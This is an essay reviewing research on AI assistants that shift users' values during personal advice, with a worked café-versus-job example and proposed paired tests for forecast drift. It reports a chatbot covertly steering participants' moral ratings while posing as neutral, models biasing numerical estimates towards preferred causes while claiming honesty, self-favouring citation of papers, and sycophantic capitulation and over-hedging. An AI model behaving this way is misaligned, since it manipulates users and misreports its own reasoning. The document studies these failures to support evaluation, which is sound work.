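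Some of the leniency that remained at two weeks might have appeared without any persuasion. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at acts that the chatbot hadn't discussed. High ratings of these acts stayed about the same during the session, which suggests that the immediate effect was real, but they had fallen significantly two weeks later.

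The sample was small. The persuasion was also deliberate, whereas an ordinary assistant that doubts a café plan isn't secretly trying to change the user's values. The experiment compared persuasion with small talk, so it can't show whether a balanced discussion of the same acts would also have changed people's ratings. Despite the title, participants rated particular acts, not general values. The chatbot had a weaker and less consistent effect on how much punishment they thought people deserved.

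The chatbot's method is still a warning for anyone designing a value flag. Its instructions called it an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to steer participants through questions and comparisons without revealing its direction. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the chatbot that made small talk. A value flag phrased as a question can steer in the same way. For example, "Could you live with rebuilding your savings?" makes the user think about losing money, while "Could you live with never having tried?" makes them think about missing the chance.

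The effects in the two experiments may have lasted for different lengths of time because the experiments measured different things. A general sense that success matters could fade once the subject changes, while someone who has accepted an argument about a particular act may remember it. If so, a café owner's general priorities might recover within the hour, but a conclusion such as "this café isn't worth it" could last much longer.

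### Three kinds of distortion in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude for signs of harmful influence. They distinguish distorted beliefs about reality, distorted value judgements and distorted actions. Anthropic's summary illustrates these with someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might distort this person's beliefs by giving them a false idea of their suitability for other work. It might distort their value judgement by leading them to put job titles or pay ahead of the creative fulfilment they really care about. It might distort their actions by writing a cover letter that misrepresents what motivates them, which they then send unchanged.

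A language model rated each conversation for its potential to cause each kind of harm.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by subject. According to a chart in Anthropic's summary, about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with about 6.2% for society and culture, 5.6% for health, 3% for law and government, and 1.2% for business and finance. The rate was under 1% for education and careers, and close to zero for software development. The paper's text gives lower figures for the top three subjects, about 8% for relationships and 5% for each of the other two.

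A café conversation would probably count as business or careers, where the rates are low. But those categories presumably include a lot of routine work, such as spreadsheets and job applications, so the rate among people deciding whether to leave a job could be much higher.

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values were beforehand. If a user writes "You're right, security matters more to me", they may have realised something about themselves or given in to the assistant. The researchers compare this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Whether that control causes harm depends on how the doctor uses it.

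The researchers looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the assistant.

The value judgement ratings also depend heavily on whether the user hands the judgement to the assistant. A case is rated severe when the user does this systematically, for example by saying that they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance. A conversation in which the assistant offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values is rated as having no potential for distortion. The conversations in *Deflecting the Value Compass* would probably have been rated "none" or "mild", although they shifted people's priorities. The low rates are therefore weak evidence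 about how often this less obvious kind of influence happens.

### Why user ratings reward the problem

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a distorted value judgement or action had occurred, partly because those signs included expressions of regret. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

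If developers train a model on end-of-chat ratings, they risk rewarding it for confident verdicts that users later regret. The café owner gives a thumbs-up the day they get a clear answer, but learns only years later whether it suited them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite harmful influence. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't change the share of harmful replies much, so it offered no reliable protection.

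A better scoring system would also need to consider more than a reply's wording. The model that graded these replies sometimes gave identical advice different grades only because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained against such a grader could learn to add the phrase to every verdict. Sharma and colleagues suggest considering users' long-term outcomes. For the café, that could mean asking for a rating several months after the decision.

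### When a change of values is legitimate

An assistant can't avoid this problem by trying never to affect anyone's values. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of LessWrong posts, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* makes the same argument from the premise that values are malleable.

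Some apparent changes of values are really changes of belief. Suppose a user with a *w* of 0.40 assumes that the café has a 20% risk of closing. At that risk, the flip point is about 0.29, so opening the café is the better choice. When they learn that the risk is 60%, keeping the job becomes better, and they change their choice even though their *w* is still 0.40.

Reflection can change a user's values. A user who tries to describe an ordinary Tuesday at the café may realise that they mainly want to get away from their current manager. Few people would call that undue influence, even if the assistant suggested the exercise. It would be different if the assistant mentioned the savings in nine messages out of ten until the user could think of little else. Even if each remark were true, a user who noticed the repetition would have reason to feel pushed.

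Sharma and colleagues hold that values are something "each person must discover for themselves", and compare their view to Carl Rogers's approach to psychotherapy, which aims to restore people's ability to sense their own values and act on them. On this view, a good conversation can bring people closer to what they care about. Someone who has never wondered how much risk they would take for a café can only guess when the assistant first asks, and it would be odd to hold them to that guess after they have thought about it more.

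On the other hand, the user formed their earlier priorities over years without the assistant, and will probably live with them long after the chat. The experiment with 200 people gives some reason to protect those priorities. All three groups moved the same way on average, which suggests a common push. If the conversations had only helped people discover their own values, we might expect some groups to move towards personal values and others towards social ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because every dilemma set personal values against social ones, and thinking longer about a stranger's problem might make anyone more sympathetic to the stranger's interests.

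But earlier values aren't automatically more authentic. The twenty-year wish for a café may have come from a film, and a strong attachment to security may have come from an anxious parent. If the assistant always deferred to what the user said first, it would prevent the kind of legitimate change defended in the LessWrong posts.

I think how the change came about matters more than which answer came first. The user should be able to say what changed their mind, and should still accept the change after learning how the assistant steered the conversation. Another useful test is whether the opposite emphasis would have moved them just as far the other way. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot chose which way to argue based on the participant's first rating, not the merits of the case. Its individual arguments may have been reasonable, but it selected them to reach a target.

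How long a change in the user's values lasts is a poor test of whether it came from real insight or hidden persuasion. The effect of one hidden attempt at persuasion appears to have lasted two weeks, and a real insight can fade by the next morning.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also warns that judging whether influence is permissible may require close attention to context, and notes that people sometimes defend interference by claiming that it leaves the other person better off. An assistant that thinks the café is a mistake could easily reason this way and treat any move towards security as a sign of better judgment. It should question changes it agrees with as readily as those it doesn't.

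People can resist some of a chatbot's influence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured lower defence spending, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured higher spending. But those chatbots framed the facts around values that the people who resisted tended not to share. People may resist less when a friendly assistant just spends more time on one side.

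### Recording the user's priorities first

The simplest protection against changing the user's values is to ask about their priorities before objecting. The user usually needs to hear the forecast before answering a question about values, but the assistant can instead ask what level of risk would change their decision: "How high would the risk of closing have to be before you'd rather keep your job?" The user can answer this before hearing the assistant's estimate.

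Suppose the user says 70%. On the original scores, their *w* is about 0.51. The assistant then gives its forecast of 60% and explains what the user stands to lose. Twenty minutes later, the user says they wouldn't go ahead at anything above 50%, which puts their *w* at about 0.43. The forecast hasn't changed, but the better option has. The assistant could say:

> Earlier you said you'd go ahead with up to a 70% risk, and now you've said 50%. Did something change your mind, or have I just talked a lot about the savings?

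If the user replies that they had forgotten about their daughter's university fees, they have a good reason for the change, and the assistant should use the new answer. If they can't think of a reason, the assistant shouldn't insist on the old answer, but it can suggest that they come back to the question later.

A record of the user's answers has limits. Reading their first answer back to them could pressure them to return to it, because people like to appear consistent. *Deflecting the Value Compass* also cites evidence that asking people to reflect on their values can change what they report, so the assistant may have influenced even the first answer. A small shift, such as from 70% to 65%, may not reflect a real change in the user's values.

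If the assistant has already objected, it can still look at what the user wrote in their first message. It should quote the user's words, since a summary such as "values independence" would add the assistant's interpretation. If the assistant saves a note for later conversations that the user "puts security first" after a long discussion of the savings, it could turn a brief shift into a permanent assumption. It would be safer to save the user's own words, with the date and whether they came before or after the objection.

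Researchers have more time than an assistant to measure a person's values before a conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 124 participants answered moral dilemmas alone a week before a session in which some of them discussed the dilemmas with a model, and again two weeks after it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* likewise suggests measuring values before a conversation, separately from it or some time afterwards. An assistant can't ask a user to wait a week before chatting, but it can suggest a break before an irreversible step.

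In the café example, the user could write down how much risk they would accept, close the chat, and answer the same question again the next day before signing the lease. This should help with changes in values that fade quickly, though not with ones that last. The user might also lose the shop by waiting if another tenant wants it.

The assistant doesn't need any of this for the café financed by a loan against the home, because a small shift in the user's priorities wouldn't change the advice.

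## Testing whether an assistant keeps the two apart

An evaluator can test whether an assistant separates its forecast from its advice by changing either the user's priorities or the evidence while keeping the other fixed. If the priorities change, the assistant should give the same risk of the café closing, and it should change its advice only if the priorities have shifted enough to favor a different choice. If the evidence changes, the stated risk should change too.

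### The paired test

For the first half of the test, the evaluator writes several messages that contain the same budget and differ in one sentence. One user says, "Losing my savings would bother me more than never having tried." Another says, "Never having tried would bother me more than losing my savings." A third doesn't mention priorities.

The sentences should match closely because wording alone can have a large effect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined a benchmark in which users object to a model's answers. One feature of the wording, which the researchers call "naming", changed the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points.

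The sentence about priorities also shouldn't contain evidence about the café. "I've wanted this ever since I managed my aunt's café" expresses a wish, but it also mentions experience, which could reasonably lower the assistant's estimate of the risk. It's also best to leave out numbers. "I'd go ahead even at a 90% risk" states the user's values clearly, but the 90% might raise the assistant's estimate.

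In the second half, the user always says that independence and security matter equally, while the evidence changes. In one version, the landlord has cut the rent by a third. In another, the previous tenant's accounts show takings a third lower than the budget assumes.

The results below are invented. Each risk is an average over 20 replies to the same message, and the value weights are the evaluator's rough estimates from what the user said.

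| User's message | Value weight | Stated risk | Better option at that risk | Assistant's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget, savings matter more | 0.3 | 68% | Keep the job | Keep the job |
| Original budget, no priorities given | Unknown | 61% | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| Original budget, trying matters more | 0.7 | 50% | Open | Open |
| Lower rent, both matter equally | 0.5 | 52% | Open | Open |
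| Original budget, both matter equally | 0.5 | 60% | Open, narrowly | Open, narrowly |
| Lower takings, both matter equally | 0.5 | 70% | Keep the job, narrowly | Keep the job, narrowly |

The advice is right in every row, so an evaluator who looked only at the advice would pass this assistant. But the stated risk fell from 68% to 50% when the user's priorities changed and the budget didn't. That 18-point drift should be close to zero. It is as large as the difference in stated risk between a rent cut (52%) and a third less trade (70%), so the user's priorities affected the forecast as much as the new evidence did.

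This drift could also lead to bad advice. The flip point is 0.43 at a risk of 50% and 0.51 at a risk of 68%. About 13% of users in the assumed range have a value weight between those two points, and for them the drift alone would change which option looked better.

Without the second half of the test, an assistant could get a perfect score by telling everyone "60%" and ignoring the previous tenant's accounts. The test works best when the assistant's first forecast is near 50%, because a forecast of 95% has little room to rise. Such forecasts may be hard to get, since *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to give probabilities near the extremes when asked for a single number.

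The direction of the drift also matters. Here the assistant gave a lower risk estimate to the user who wanted the café more, which looks like telling people what they hope to hear. Another assistant might exaggerate the risk to hold back people who seem too keen. These opposite drifts can cancel out when an evaluator averages over many decisions, so it's worth reporting the average size of the drift as well as its average direction.

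Some drift will be due to chance. If single replies to the same message typically differ from their average by 8 points, 20 replies per message give a margin of error of about 5 points on the difference between two messages. That is small enough to detect a drift of 18 points but not one of 3. With 100 replies per message, the margin falls to about 2 points. The evaluator also needs a few dozen different cases, because more replies about one café provide little evidence about how the assistant handles other decisions.

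### Three further checks

The evaluator first checks whether the assistant adds a value flag even when every plausible weighting gives the same verdict. The evaluator sends the original café case, which needs a flag, and the version financed by a loan against the home, which doesn't. Suppose the assistant flags 92% of replies about the first and 88% of replies about the second. If the two kinds of case are equally common, a flag raises the chance that the user's values affect the verdict from 50% to only 51%. With rates of 90% and 10%, a flag would raise it to 90%.

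The second check is whether the assistant flags its uncertainty as often when it agrees with the user as when it disagrees. A fair comparison needs two cases with equal doubt about the verdict. On the original scores, opening a café with a 40% risk of closing suits most users in the assumed range, but approving it would be wrong for about 31% of them. At a 95% risk, keeping the job suits most users, and objecting to the café would also be wrong for about 31%. The assistant should therefore flag its uncertainty about equally often in the two cases. If it does so much more often when it objects, it is probably using the flag to soften bad news.

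The third check is whether readers can tell from the reply how confident the assistant is about the facts. Before the test, the evaluator records the assistant's estimate of the chance that the café will close, say 60%. Readers who haven't seen that number are then asked how likely the assistant thinks the café is to close, and how sure it is that opening would be wrong for this user. Half of them read the full reply, and half read it without the statement that the assistant is unsure about the user's values. If readers of the full reply give lower answers to the first question, the statement has made the forecast seem less confident.

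The evaluator should check each reader's error as well as the average estimate. If the assistant means 60%, but half the readers think it means 30% and the other half think it means 90%, the average is correct even though every reader has misunderstood the reply. Readers should also state their own belief about the café separately, since they may understand the assistant and still disagree with it.

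### What existing tests cover

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is the closest existing test to the first half. It tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. For some, the model had to estimate a probability. For others, it had to make a decision, given how bad each kind of error would be. The worse a missed case is compared with a false alarm, the lower the probability at which the model should act.

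If a model keeps its forecast separate from these costs, all its answers on a given case should fit a single probability, and only the threshold for acting should change. This was largely true of the most capable models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models shown in detail, had the thresholds closest to those in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the same decision as a bet.

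So a strong model can keep facts and priorities apart when it gets the priorities as exact costs and gives a short answer. An ordinary conversation about a café has no exact costs and involves longer answers.

Strong models can also let their preferences affect their estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own typical answer without the bet, so an unaffected model's estimates would fall on the good side about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

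In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that its answer was honest. Asking an assistant whether the user's hopes influenced its forecast therefore can't replace comparing forecasts. These results probably reflect the models' own values more than the user's. An evaluator could test for that in the café case by changing a detail that might bear on the assistant's values, such as whether the profits would go to charity.

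*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tests whether a model keeps the same factual judgement when the user's framing changes. It takes 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset and presents each in three versions, in which the user claims to know that it is correct, claims to know that it is incorrect, or claims not to know whether it is correct. The main score is the share of statements on which the model gives the same judgement whether the user calls them correct or incorrect.

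The seven models date from 2024 and 2025. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by over 35% when the user was right and fell by nearly 30% when the user was wrong. Its calibration error was about 68 points higher in its worst condition than in its best, compared with about 15 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of the models were more consistent about statements they had misjudged in the neutral version, so a consistent answer isn't necessarily correct.

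The café test differs from *AssertBench* in two useful ways. A user who claims to know that a statement is false might know something, so a small shift in the assistant's confidence can be reasonable, but a user's wish to run a café is no evidence about the rent and shouldn't shift the estimate at all. *AssertBench*'s main score also counts only reversals, so it would miss a drop from 68% to 55% in the assistant's estimate of the café's risk of closing, because the assistant would still predict that it would close.

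*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known benchmark for personal advice. It measures social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers. The models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for the human advisers.

The same benchmark has a paired test that uses 1,591 accounts of conflicts in which readers of a Reddit forum had sided with the writer. A model rewrote each account from the other person's point of view. On average, the tested models told both sides that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of pairs. Rates ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model. Newer models have since replaced all the tested models.

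Two people in a moral conflict usually can't both be in the right, but a café can suit one partner in a couple and not the other. An evaluator who adapts this design should therefore expect the assistant to give both partners the same estimate of the risk, but possibly different verdicts. An assistant that flags its uncertainty about a user's values well might also score badly on *ELEPHANT*, because the benchmark counts hedged or vague suggestions as a form of sycophancy.

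In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang audited the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. Evaluators therefore have good reason to change one sentence by hand rather than have a model rewrite the user's whole message.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where another model played a user who pushed back over five messages. It scored the substance of the advice separately from how well the model acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. The models gave in or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test this. Prompting the models to put accuracy first made this much less common, but often made them cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its rate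 of failing to acknowledge the user properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

An evaluator who used only the paired test could miss that drawback. But *FIGS* doesn't separate facts from values, because its substance score covers both what the model claims and what it recommends.

Other tests from 2026 do separate the two. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* distinguishes accepting a user's false claim from adopting a user's opinion after starting out neutral. *Don't Blame The Preferences* reports separate rates for abandoning correct answers, echoing opinions and protecting the user's self-image. *MemSyco-Bench* has one task in which stored memories of the user shouldn't affect a factual judgement and another in which the assistant should use them to personalise its answer. *When Personalization Misleads* tests factual and personalised questions together and finds that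 personalisation can distort the facts.

These tests mostly use different questions for facts and for preferences. None appears to vary the evidence and the user's values separately within the same personal decision, so they can't show whether the 60% changes when the verdict does.

A test shouldn't count a change of verdict as a failure by itself. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: a cue from the user, a shift towards the user, and a resulting loss of sound judgement. An assistant that recommends opening the café after learning that the user cares most about independence meets the first two but not the third. When an assistant changes a factual claim, a test should likewise distinguish justified corrections from giving in. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points to two recent tests that report these separately, rather than combining them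 in a single rate of changed answers.

### Failures and how they show

| Failure | Sign in the test |
|---|---|
| Value flags on everything | Flags are about as common when the user's values can't change the verdict |
| Facts softened under pressure | The stated risk falls after the user pleads or insists without new information |
| Verdict hidden in the choice of facts | The stated risk stays the same, but the surrounding facts favour one option |
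| Flag followed by insistence | The advice stays the same whatever the user answers |

*Recognition Without Authorization* provides some evidence of the first failure. It compared four low-cost models with the top-rated comments on a Reddit relationship forum. In 153 posts, at least 70% of the qualifying comments used language in favour of leaving, often because of abuse or infidelity. On a scale from 0 (all language about staying) to 1 (all about leaving), the top comments on these posts scored 0.87 and the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. The gap was larger when the commenters agreed more with each other.

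The forum is quick to recommend break-ups, so its consensus can't be treated as the correct answer. But the models also stayed cautious when they all agreed that a post described something harmful. They scored 0.39 on those posts, compared with 0.28 on posts where none of them saw harm, and hedged nine times as much as the commenters. An assistant with the same habit would add "it depends what matters to you" to its advice about the loan against the home.

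A single message usually does not reveal whether an assistant softens under pressure. In the *FIGS* conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. The most common failure was changing a supported position because of the user's insistence, distress or status, which occurred in 33% of the relevant conversations on average. The evaluator can add a second message to the café test, such as "I really need you to believe in this", and ask about the risk again. For comparison, another user could send the previous tenant's accounts instead.

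An assistant can imply a verdict through its choice of facts, even if it gives no forecast or advice. Betley and colleagues had a user compare an interesting job with a better-paid but duller offer, and ask only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One relevant paper argues that people can reshape a dull job to make it more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic, its developer, but in 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic.

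A single reply would not reveal this, because the paper is real and relevant in both cases. The evaluator has to count how often each fact appears across many replies. The cases compared should differ in something irrelevant to the user's decision, as the company names were here. If they differ in the user's priorities instead, the assistant may have good reason to mention different facts.

An assistant may say it is unsure what the user values and then insist on its advice anyway. To test for this, the evaluator gives opposite answers to the assistant's question. If the assistant asks whether the user would be glad to have run the café even if it closed, the evaluator answers yes as one user and no as another. If the assistant recommends keeping the job to both, the answer didn't affect its recommendation. An assistant may also keep repeating its advice after the user has decided. This seems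 rare in current models, since Pulipaka and colleagues found at most three conversations per run in which a model failed to respect the user's choices.

### Using one model to grade another

Evaluators often have a language model grade replies, because thousands are too many for people to read. The main measure in the paired test hardly needs a grader, since a simple program can find "60%" in a reply. Deciding whether a sentence states a fact or a value is much harder. "You'd lose most of your savings" is a factual claim, but "You'd throw away everything you've worked for" combines the same claim with a judgement.

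Graders can disagree sharply about such cases. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) compared two model graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.883 for whether a model had abandoned its side in a debate, but only 0.360 for whether it had accepted a false premise. One grader found acceptance in 12.4% of turns and the other in 39.2%, partly because it's hard to tell acceptance from a polite sidestep. Deciding whether "this could be a stretch" is a forecast or a judgement seems at least as hard.

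Two graders can agree and both be wrong. If both learned from similar text that keeping a secure job is sensible, both may read "the sensible choice is to stay" as a neutral summary. Comparing their grades with people's helps, but people disagree too. On a similar scale for sycophancy, the grader in *FIGS* had an agreement of 0.75 with human labels, higher than the 0.60 between people. Its agreement fell to 0.63 on a fresh set of conversations.

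Graders can also favour an answer because of the model it is attributed to. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents chose the best of four answers labelled with different models' names, although one model had written all four. On maths proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%, when chance would give 25%. On a set of general questions, asking for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. The evaluator should therefore delete the models' names before grading, and hide the user's stated priorities when the grader only has to judge the forecast.

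Word counts avoid these preferences. *Recognition Without Authorization* used lists of hedges and confident phrases, and two people checked a sample of 50 pairs of replies. Where both saw a clear difference in certainty, they agreed on which reply was more certain in 24 of 25 cases. But a word count doesn't show whether "depends" refers to the rent or to the user's priorities, and the café test requires that distinction.

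An evaluator can use human readers to test whether a reply keeps facts and values apart, without having to define the boundary between them. The evaluator gives two groups the same reply about the original café and asks them to choose between keeping the job and opening the café. One group chooses for someone who would hate to lose their savings, and the other for someone who would hate never to have tried. If the reply keeps facts and values apart, the first group should mostly choose the job and the second should mostly choose the café. If both groups choose the job, the reply has probably passed on the assistant's own priorities, even if a grader marked every sentence in it as factual.
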